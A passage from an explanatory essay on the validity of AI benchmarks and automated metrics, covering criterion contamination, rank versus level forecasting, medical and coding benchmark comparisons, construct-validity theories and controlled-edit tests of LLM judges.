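| SwedishFacts (Swedish people and events) | 0.51 | 0.035 (not significant) |

The translated exam predicts how models rank on Skolprov and Exam-ET about equally well, but it adds five times as much to the forecast for Skolprov. For Exam-ET, size and reading ability already accounted for 95.4 per cent of the variance. The translated exam accounted for about half of the remaining 4.6 per cent, so its contribution was small partly because there was little variance left to explain.

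R² cannot fall when a regression gains a predictor, even a useless one. The increase for SwedishFacts is larger than Exam-ET's, but it is compatible with the added predictor making no real contribution. SwedishFacts was also the only test with open-ended answers, so its local subject matter may not be the only reason for the poor forecast.

### When the score influences the criterion

Criterion contamination occurs when the metric affects the outcome used to check it. If the company shows its ranking to customers before asking how helpful each system was, some customers will report what the ranking led them to expect. If it gives the top-ranked system its best engineers, that system will probably do well even if the ranking was arbitrary. Either would raise the validity coefficient without making the metric better.

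Contamination can also enter through arithmetic. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, describe a contest for AI agents that diagnose faults and plan maintenance for industrial equipment. Each team had a public score, which it could see while developing its agent, and a hidden score from new scenarios. The official score for each track gave the public score a weight of 0.6 and the hidden score a weight of 0.3. (The remaining 0.1 went to a text-matching score, which the organisers had left on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it hardly counted.)

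Suppose the public and hidden scores were unrelated and had the same spread. The public score would still correlate with the official score at 0.6/√(0.6² + 0.3²), or 0.89. Anyone who used the official score as the criterion would wrongly conclude that the public score was an excellent predictor. Patel and colleagues avoided this error by correlating the public scores with the hidden scores alone.

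### Public and hidden ranks in a 149-team contest

All teams used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. In the planning track they could change the instructions for planning a job, and in the execution track they could change the software that carried out the plan. The public and hidden phases each had 11 scenarios, and the hidden ones involved types of equipment that the teams had not seen. Of the 149 registered teams, the organisers could compare public and hidden scores for only 20 in planning and 13 in execution. The Spearman correlation between the two scores was 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution.

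Thirteen teams are too few to establish Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a second paper led by IBM's Dhaval Patel, gives a 95 per cent interval for the correlation from about −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the execution result only suggestive. The interval is compatible with a moderately useful forecast or a badly misleading one, though it counts against a strong positive correlation.

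The scores were also coarse. One scenario was worth nine points, and the 13 execution teams had only five different public scores. The public leader fell from eight successes out of 11 to five, while two other teams rose from five to seven. If an agent succeeded on 55 per cent of scenarios in the long run, and the scenarios were independent, its count would typically vary by 1.7 from one set of 11 to another, so changes of two or three scenarios are not unusual. With only 11 scenarios, even a public score that measured exactly the right thing could have produced a weak correlation.

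Selection may also explain part of the average fall of 11.3 points in planning. The organisers sent each team's best public entry to the hidden phase, and the best of several noisy attempts is likely to have been lucky. But selection cannot explain all of the fall, because the organisers selected execution entries in the same way and their average fell by only 1.4 points.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* uses the contest to argue that leaderboards should be judged by whether their rankings transfer to new conditions, and it proposes three increasingly strict tests. The first holds back a random share of a benchmark's scenarios, keeping the same mix of types. Because the new scenarios resemble the old ones, failing this test counts against a leaderboard much more than passing counts in its favor. The second ranks agents on all but one type of equipment and checks whether the ranking holds on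 the type left out. Of the three tests, this is the closest to the contest's hidden phase. The third changes the requests without changing the task, for example by rewording them, renaming a machine, shifting the dates or adding irrelevant details.

The paper also proposes a composite score for ranking each agent configuration c:

PV(c) = α × (mean score) − β × (variation in rank across the tests) − γ × (spread of scores across scenarios)

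It gives no values for the weights α, β and γ, and nobody has tested the formula. The name, short for predictive validity, is a little misleading because predictive validity is a property of scores across many systems, not of a single agent. The formula gives higher values to agents with high, stable scores, which may not improve the forecast. The plan is to choose the weights that best match the rankings in the two harder tests, so an independent check of the formula would need new rankings.

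All three tests use benchmarks from one family. The paper acknowledges that it has no data on outcomes in real plants, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms it raises.

### Forecasting the order and forecasting the level

In the contest's planning track, the public scores were higher on average than the later scores but preserved much of the entries' ranking. The average barely changed in the execution track, but the ranking did not hold.

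R² can measure how well a forecast gets the level right. If y is a system's actual score, ŷ its predicted score and ȳ the average of all the actual scores, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

This formula can give a negative R² on new systems. Suppose three systems score 40, 50 and 60, but the forecasts were 60, 70 and 80. The forecasts rank the systems correctly, so Spearman's ρ is 1. The squared forecast errors sum to 1,200, while the squared distances of the scores from their average sum to 200, so R² is 1 − 1,200/200 = −5. Predicting 50 for every system would have given an R² of 0.

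*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found a milder form of this pattern in real data. Running agents on a full benchmark is expensive, so Ndzomga tested whether results on some of the tasks could predict an agent's score on all of them. The study covered eight benchmarks and several ways of choosing tasks. Some tests predicted scores for agents whose scaffold was absent from the data used to build the forecast, and others predicted each new agent's score from agents submitted earlier.

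With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average ρ stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across the tests, while R² ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. On Online Mind2Web, R² was negative for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, even though ρ was above 0.90.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best selection method, which an evaluator would not know in advance. Averaged over all the methods, ρ ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 and R² from 0.46 to 0.74.

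Some of the rank agreement also arises because the selected tasks are part of the full benchmark. Ndzomga's preferred method, which keeps tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents solved, retained 95 of Online Mind2Web's 300 tasks. If all 300 tasks were unrelated and equally variable, the total on any 95 would still correlate with the full total at √(95/300), or 0.56. The observed correlations are well above that, but they don't test whether the ranking would hold on new tasks.

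Ndzomga recommends reporting rankings from the smaller set and absolute scores from the full benchmark. Rankings suit a leaderboard but are less helpful to a plant manager who needs an agent that succeeds four times out of five. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes an industrial benchmark in which the pass rate fell from 80.6 to 48.6 per cent when researchers phrased the requests loosely, as a machine operator might. Even if every agent fell by the same amount and kept its rank, a manager relying on the original score would badly overestimate how often the agent succeeds.

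### Does forecasting another benchmark count?

Benchmark scores can predict each other well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, so they built a program, BenchPress, to predict the rest. It converts scores to log-odds, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. It then fits two numbers for each model and two weights for each benchmark to reproduce the known scores.

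When the researchers hid known scores, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual score. They also predicted scores for 27 models using only data from before each model's release, plus five of the model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points, so the method works nearly as well on new models. Part of the error is probably noise in the scores. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, rerunning a benchmark with the same prompts can change its result by one to three points, and using different testing software can change it by more than five.

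This is real forecasting, and a laboratory can use it to check whether it already knows roughly what another benchmark's result will be before paying for it. If the predictions are accurate, the other benchmark would have little incremental validity, since most of its information is already available.

A benchmark's ability to predict scores on other benchmarks is weaker evidence about performance in use. Benchmarks often share features that real work lacks, such as clear instructions, a single attempt and an answer that a program can check. If they all overrate models that are good at tidy problems, they will predict each other's scores accurately while making the same error about how well those models work for customers. The accuracy of the predictions may also depend on the kind of benchmark. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites a comparison of six agent benchmarks in which rank correlations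 ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a benchmark with predictable scores may still be worth running, because it can show where a model fails and how the model handles new kinds of data.

### Medical exams and patient records

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compared MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams, with doctors' decisions instead of another benchmark. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten patient records at a large academic medical centre in which a doctor had recorded the same drug or diagnosis. They then tested whether models could reach the doctor's decision from the notes.

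The first three columns of figures below are their results for seven models. The last column follows from the other three, assuming they all cover the same matched cases. Rounding could shift its values by a few points.

| Model | Correct on MedQA (%) | Correct on records (%) | Correct on records after a right MedQA answer (%) | Correct on records after a wrong MedQA answer (%, derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
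| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

Pearson's r between the seven models' scores on the exam and on the records is −0.06, although Alaa and colleagues describe a modest correlation. A hospital that chose by exam score would have picked PMY MedLlama over Llama 3, even though Llama 3 scored 12 points higher on the records. However, seven models is a very small sample, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the records. Without GPT-4, r rises to 0.18.

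The exam was a better predictor for single questions. Alaa and colleagues compared models' accuracy on the records after a right MedQA answer with their overall accuracy on the records, and found little improvement. But overall accuracy includes the cases that follow right answers, so this comparison understates the difference. Comparing right answers with wrong ones gives a larger gap of 36 points for PMY MedLlama and 27 for Orpomed, although only 3 for GPT-4. For most of these models, a right exam answer signaled a better chance of handling the same condition in a real patient's notes. Exam scores failed to predict how the models compared with each other on the records, which is the kind of comparison a leaderboard offers.

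The format probably contributed. MedQA questions come with a short list of possible answers, unlike a doctor's notes. The models' accuracy fell when the researchers lengthened the list. Exam questions also leave out most of the irrelevant detail that fills real records.

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96 per cent on MedQA, which leaves little room to separate newer models from one another. It also cites a review that found only four peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical workflows, so researchers have few real outcomes to forecast.

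### Passing tests and getting code accepted

Software offers a more convenient criterion, because a project's maintainers already decide which changes to accept. SWE-bench Verified gives agents 500 real problems from open-source projects and runs automated tests on their solutions. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared those tests with maintainers' judgment. It asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 solutions by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

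The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR allowed for this inconsistency by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, and the average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the average test score. Some of the rejected code was untidy or did not follow the project's conventions, but some failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the program.

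The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI solutions as often as good human ones, which METR could not check directly. METR also told the maintainers that the solutions had passed automated tests. This probably made them more lenient, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. In a small check, maintainers accepted a failing solution for only one of 27 problems. The assumption may hold less well for other coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) focuses on detecting such tests. Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted solutions can cancel out in an average score but still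 give individual models the wrong rank.

METR's result mainly concerns the level of the scores. METR does not claim that the benchmark is useless for comparing models, which five models would be too few to settle, or that the agents could not have done better. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The evidence that acceptance rose more slowly than test scores is weaker. The difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, and it shrank to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had led the field on release. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap may be different for current agents.

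### What models report and what they do

Some researchers give language models personality questionnaires and use the scores to predict how the models will behave. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with questions written for AI systems, about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered 300 questions 30 times. The answers yielded five scales, each with an alpha of at least 0.93.

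For the criterion, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five qualities. The questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.09 with these ratings, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Given the noise in the human ratings, the highest possible correlations were between 0.55 and 0.78. People's ratings were most reliable for guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse requests, yet the questionnaire's correlation with them was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but its questionnaire score hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

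Contreras also had three LLM judges rate the answers. For responsiveness, which covers adapting to users and engaging with them, the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. This suggests that a study using only LLM judges as its criterion could report a promising result for a metric that predicts people's ratings only weakly. However, the difference between the two correlations is barely significant, and Contreras didn't correct for testing several scales, so the finding needs to be replicated.

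### Is prediction all that matters?

Relying on a forecast without knowing why it works is risky, though a practical buyer might care only that it works. Suppose a company's helpfulness metric only counts words, and stronger systems happen to write longer answers.

| System | Problems solved (%) | Average words at first | Average words a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 500 | 250 |
| B | 75 | 450 | 200 |
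| C | 70 | 400 | 400 |
| D | 65 | 350 | 350 |
| E | 60 | 300 | 300 |

At first the metric's correlation with problems solved is 1.00. During the year, the developers of A and B make their systems concise without changing how many problems they solve. The correlation drops to −0.50, and the company's ranking now puts the two best systems last. This happens without any developer gaming the metric, though deliberate optimisation could make the metric fail in the same way.

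In principle, predictive tests alone could justify a metric, since one that forecast well in every condition would be good enough whatever it measured. But there are far too many possible conditions to test. The company could have tried new topics, customers and languages and found a near-perfect correlation each time, as long as the better systems kept writing longer answers. It should have tested concise systems too, but to think of that, someone had to suspect that the metric was counting words.

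A metric that predicts outcomes for unknown reasons can still be useful when conditions are stable and outcomes arrive quickly, because the company can keep checking the forecasts and drop the metric when they fail. Relying on it is much riskier when outcomes take years to appear or when one bad decision could do serious harm. The company then has to use the metric before it can check the forecast, so it needs some other reason to believe that the score reflects helpfulness.

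## Construct validity: does the score mean what it says?

Developers usually defend a metric by showing that it agrees with people. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The metric's scores correlate with human ratings.
2. Human ratings measure the construct.
3. So the metric measures the construct.

The second premise is often doubtful, because raters may lack a clear definition or reward the wrong things. But the argument can fail even when both premises are true, because correlation is not transitive. If X correlates with Y, and Y correlates with Z, X may still be uncorrelated with Z.

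### How two good correlations can hide a zero

Suppose the people who rated the chatbot answers rewarded helpfulness and politeness equally, and that the two qualities are uncorrelated and vary equally across answers. The ratings would correlate with each quality at 1/√2, or about 0.71. A metric that responded only to politeness would then correlate with the ratings at 0.71, but its correlation with helpfulness would be zero.

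The general limits follow from a short calculation. Let X be the metric's score, Y the human rating and Z the construct, each rescaled to have a variance of 1. The best straight-line prediction of X from Y leaves a remainder with a variance of 1 − r(X, Y)², and the best prediction of Z from Y leaves a remainder with a variance of 1 − r(Y, Z)². Neither remainder correlates with Y, so r(X, Z) equals r(X, Y) × r(Y, Z) plus the covariance of the two remainders. A covariance cannot be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, so r(X, Z) must lie between the two values of

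r(X, Y) × r(Y, Z) ± √[(1 − r(X, Y)²) × (1 − r(Y, Z)²)]

If both known correlations are 0.7, the limits are 0.49 ± 0.51, or −0.02 and 1.00. The third correlation is certain to be positive only if the squares of the other two add up to more than 1, and even then it may be weak. In the healthcare studies described earlier, the median correlation between LLM judges and experts was 0.69. If the experts' ratings correlated with the true quality of care at 0.9, a judge that correlated with the experts at 0.69 could correlate with true quality at anything from 0.31 to 0.94.

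How closely the metric tracks helpfulness depends on what else the ratings contain. Suppose the ratings correlate at 0.7 with both the metric and helpfulness. If the ratings were helpfulness plus random error that the metric could not predict, the metric would track helpfulness perfectly, since 0.7/0.7 is 1. The low end of the range requires raters with a consistent bias that the metric shares. Learned metrics are especially prone to this because a model trained on ratings can learn the raters' consistent biases, such as a liking for politeness, though not their random errors.

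In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl imagined a creativity test that correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle. They estimated that at least 36 per cent of the variance in test scores reflects creativity, but called this tentative because the test and the puzzle might both also measure something other than creativity.

Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, describes a speed-dating study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts and scored how attracted the daters were to each other. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the raters' at between 0.21 and 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative words as a sign of rejection, when in these transcripts such words weakly predicted attraction. This was a single study, and exchanging details is an imperfect sign of attraction. Still, anyone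 who had looked only at the agreement between ChatGPT and the raters would have overestimated how well either could judge attraction.

A metric's errors can also differ between the groups a researcher wants to compare. Pita reports a study in which language models classified 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 categories, the best model's errors varied with the interviewees' characteristics, in one case by enough to reverse the apparent relationship. A smaller model trained on the same human labels showed this pattern in only one category, so the difficulty of the task does not explain it.

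### Four accounts of a valid measure

If agreement with raters is not enough to connect the score to the construct, something else must. Theorists of psychological testing have proposed four main candidates.

Cronbach and Meehl argue that a theory connects a test score to a construct. In their view, saying what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the system of laws a nomological network, and at least some of its laws must involve things that people can observe. Their main example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test needs no interpretation if it is used only to forecast sweating. But if its publisher says that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition. Further results could settle the dispute. In their example, the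 test also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. A theory of anxiety can explain this pattern, which is not what a theory of ambition would have predicted.

This account is attractive because it doesn't need a perfect criterion. A measure can even turn out to be better than the criterion that first justified it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and people used them to find simpler laws, such as stable melting points. People now generally trust the thermometer even when a room feels warmer than the reading. An automated metric could in principle become a better measure than its human raters in the same way.

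The main difficulty is that a failed prediction has several possible explanations. If helpfulness scores do not rise with the number of problems that users solve, the metric may be poor, the count of solved problems may be poor, or the theory linking the two may be wrong. People who hold different theories will also disagree about the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and one who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not. Schimmack raises a practical objection in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*: few psychologists have ever done this validation work, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

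Messick argued that validity is a property of what people conclude from a score and what they do with it. One argument for this view is that the same number can suit one purpose and do harm in another. A hospital could safely have used the American health programs described earlier to plan its budget, but they did harm when hospitals treated low predicted costs as low need. Messick's account treats such harm as a validity problem because it counts the consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Critics reply that this makes validity so broad that it is hard to say where anyone has established it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* adds that an account concerned mainly with what follows from a score does little to help work out what the construct is.

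Michael Kane refined Messick's approach into a procedure. The investigator states the intended conclusion, lists every inference that leads to it from the score, states what each inference assumes, and gathers evidence for and against each assumption. For the company's helpfulness metric, the inferences might run from the scores on these prompts to scores on similar prompts, then to helpfulness, and finally to a decision about which system to buy. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of any one can bring down the argument. Kane's account is the most practical of the four because it shows investigators where to look for problems and lets them retreat to a weaker claim. It helps least with the inference from score to construct, where Kane accepts that claims about theoretical constructs usually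 need a network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offer a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, researchers should study how the attribute affects the score rather than correlations with other attributes. The politeness metric is not a valid measure of helpfulness by this definition, because making an answer more helpful would not change its score.

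The condition that the attribute exists is the difficult one. *Establishing Construct Validity* argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow matters such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but they are far from finding one for reasoning. Borsboom and colleagues could answer that if the attribute does not exist, nobody should claim to measure it. The paper considers that too strict, because people find it useful to describe and predict models' behaviour in terms of capabilities.

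The objection is weaker when the attribute belongs to a text. For example, if an answer about a medicine leaves out the dose, that omission is in the text, and an investigator can add the dose and see whether the score goes up.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hood (2009) compared the causal view with Messick's in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, and Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with Hood that the two can be combined. The causal view is about what has to be true for a score to measure something, and Kane's procedure organises the reasons for believing that it is true.

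### From psychological tests to benchmarks

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Kane's procedure to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers long used to measure progress. Models had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, and the lowest error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015. To conclude that models had become better at classifying images in general, a researcher has to make three inferences.

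The first inference is from the test photographs to new photographs of the same kind. It holds if the test set is large, its photographs are independent draws from one source, and nobody has tuned models to it. Years of reuse made that last condition doubtful. When researchers rebuilt the test set by following the original method, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new photographs, although their ranking held. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models. Tuning to the old test set should have made it larger for those models, so the researchers attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the photographs.

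The second inference is from ImageNet to other sets of images, and the evidence again supports the ranking. A study of 16 models found that those with higher ImageNet scores almost always did better on other image sets too. But the scores often fell sharply, sometimes after only slight changes to the images.

The final inference, from all these benchmarks to the task of classifying images, depends more on argument than on data. Each photograph in ImageNet has a single label, although about a fifth of the photographs have several plausible ones. The scoring rule compensates by counting an answer as correct if the right label is among a model's five guesses. A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks. One that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects visible in the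 street for the same photograph gets none. A researcher has to think about what good classification would be to see what is wrong with this rule.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often a model will be right elsewhere. By limiting the claim to rankings, they can reach a useful verdict without a full theory of image classification. This is possible partly because people broadly agree on what the task is, whereas they agree much less about what reasoning or morality is.

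For constructs like these, *Establishing Construct Validity*, which Freiesleben wrote alone, argues that researchers should draw up the network before they write any questions. It sets out four steps:

1. Choose a theory of the capability. For reasoning, the paper starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which treats reasoning as a combination of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism. Reasoning should correlate positively with working memory, and the paper adds that it should be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
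2. Build a benchmark for each task. Its items should represent the task and should not have appeared in the models' training data, and its scores should agree with those of other benchmarks for the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a score for reasoning, test many models, and check whether the correlations with other capabilities match the theory.
4. If they do not match, revise the benchmarks or the theory.

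This approach suits language models better than people in one respect, because a researcher can run the same models on as many benchmarks as the budget allows, while psychologists struggle to get the same volunteers to take dozens of tests.

The last step is the weak one. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the human theory does not predict. The paper advises suspecting the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for now, but if researchers always did this, no result could show that reasoning works differently in models than in people. The paper accepts that the human theory may need revising for language models and that there is no simple rule for deciding when.

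### What benchmark designers do in practice

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers define and justify what language model benchmarks measure. They started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, and found 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts read those 522, excluded the ones that did not introduce a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about the remaining 445.

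Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. But the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41 per cent of the papers had a widely accepted definition. For convenience, designers took all their test items from easily obtained datasets in 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks, and some of them in another 27.0 per cent. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0 per cent of the papers estimated uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models.

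Just over half of the papers (53.4 per cent) offered some evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to. The standard was not high, since designers could meet it by suggesting that their benchmark captured users' intentions better. About a third compared their results with those of another benchmark for a similar ability, and about a third with human performance.

Bean and colleagues give examples of how these choices distort the meaning of a score. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score would not measure how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school word problems, requires reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the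 three. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics problems, but want more justification before anyone treats it as a measure of logical reasoning.

They turn their findings into eight recommendations for designers:

- define what the benchmark measures
- exclude other skills, or measure them separately
- choose items that represent the whole task
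- explain the limits of any reused data
- check whether models have already seen the items
- use statistical tests when comparing models
- study the mistakes that models make
- argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid

The percentages are approximate. In a random sample of 46 papers, each read by two reviewers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out some influential benchmarks that companies released without publishing at one of the six conferences. Because it records only what designers reported, it can't establish whether a benchmark is valid, which may be true without a stated definition and false despite a careful one.

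### Changing the text and watching the verdict

A more direct test is to change the construct and see whether the score changes too. Pita describes an early example. Researchers had trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and suspected that the models were only counting shared words. They wrote new pairs of sentences that shared words but in which one sentence did not follow from the other. The models got less than 10 per cent of these pairs right, while people got 97 per cent right and random guessing would have got half.

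Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, developed this idea into a general test for LLM judges. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct alone, and change its verdict when an edit alters the construct. They define two rates:

S (invariance) = the share of harmless edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same

R (sensitivity) = the share of construct-changing edits after which the judge's verdict changes

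The construct is whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose a study found that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Extending the claim to all basins, or changing "may improve" to "substantially improves", would exaggerate it. Reordering the clauses or making the wording more formal should make no difference.

The test would be circular if it used a language model to determine which edits matter. Chen and colleagues therefore had three annotators label all 478 pairs of sentences without telling them which sentence had been edited. They kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which average agreement was below 0.75. This left 246 edits that change the construct and 96 that do not.

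Each rate is easy to maximise on its own. A judge that gives every claim the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Neither judge takes exaggeration into account, and the two rates average 0.5 for both. Chen and colleagues also prove that neither rate limits the other, so evidence that formatting and word order don't affect a judge's verdicts doesn't show whether exaggeration does.

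They go too far in concluding that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one, because S + R − 1 is 0 for both of these useless judges and for any judge that changes its verdict equally often after both kinds of edit. The better reason to report both rates is that a single number doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. An S of 0.945 with an R of 0.319 gives 0.264, and so does an S of 0.600 with an R of 0.664. The first judge misses most exaggerations but rarely changes its verdict after a harmless edit. The second catches about twice as many exaggerations but changes its verdict after 40 per cent of harmless edits. A journal that uses a judge to flag claims for an editor might prefer the second, while a company that rejects texts automatically might prefer the first.

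A judge can also trade one rate for the other by changing its verdict more or less readily. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues had each judge give a grade and applied their own cut-off, set so that S was at least 0.90. The last two columns separate edits that widen a claim from edits that make it more confident.

| Judge | Invariance (S) | Sensitivity (R) | R for wider claims | R for more confident claims |
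|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

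On average, the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that people had confirmed, but they changed their verdicts about six times as often after these edits as after harmless ones. All seven detected edits that widened a claim more often than edits that made it more confident, though the difference was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. The judges were worst at detecting the removal of a hedge such as "may", which they did only 21 per cent of the time.

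Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most exaggerations of any judge but was also the least consistent when it graded the same text again. A team that chose its judge for repeatability alone would have rejected it.

The invariance figure is probably too favourable. Chen and colleagues had planned to test whether judges ignore padding and added detail, but the annotators could not agree on whether such edits left the claim unchanged, so the average of 0.945 covers only formatting, tone and word order. It therefore does not measure the effect of length, one of the best-known sources of bias in LLM judges. The sensitivity figure may be too low, because any annotator mistakes about what counts as an exaggeration would reduce it. The seven judges also did not include the strongest models of 2026.

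Neither rate measures whether the verdicts are correct. A judge that called every fair claim exaggerated and every exaggerated claim fair would score 1 on both, because R records only whether the verdict changed. The two rates therefore need to be used alongside a comparison with correct verdicts. Chen and colleagues argue that such comparisons are weak evidence on their own, partly because surface features such as length predict many commonly used labels.

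Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, had published a similar pair of tests eight months earlier. Their program builds a metric for a new task from a small number of human ratings, by combining existing metrics with LLM judges. To test the result, they had a language model make answers worse, and separately had it reword or reorder answers without changing their quality. Sensitivity is the share of cases in which the worsened answer gets a lower score than the original. Stability depends on how far the score moves after a harmless change:

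Stability = 1 − the average of |original score − score after a harmless change|

The metrics detected the worse answer in 81.0 to 97.8 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. These figures are not comparable with the judges' average of 0.319 because the tests differ. Any drop in score counts as a detection for the metrics, so a metric that assigned scores at random would succeed half the time. Chen and colleagues counted only a change of verdict, and their judges rarely changed their verdicts after harmless edits. Their edits were also small, while a language model asked to damage an answer may damage it badly.

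The *AutoMetrics* version is stricter in one respect, because the score has to move in the right direction. But it is looser in others, because no person confirmed that the damaged answers were worse or that the reworded ones were equally good, and stability can be high merely because a metric uses a small part of its scale.

The metrics passed these tests but were still not close substitutes for human raters. On the same three datasets, their rank correlations with human ratings were between 0.32 and 0.37 with one of the two language models that Ryan and colleagues tried. Spotting deliberate damage is presumably easier than ranking two ordinary answers that differ subtly.

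Controlled edits come closer than correlations to the evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for, because the researcher changes the attribute and observes the effect on the score. They work best for constructs that a small edit can change without changing anything else. Deleting one word can easily make a claim more confident, for example, but it is much harder to make an answer slightly more helpful without also making it longer, clearer or more detailed.

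### Testing answers when nobody knows the right one

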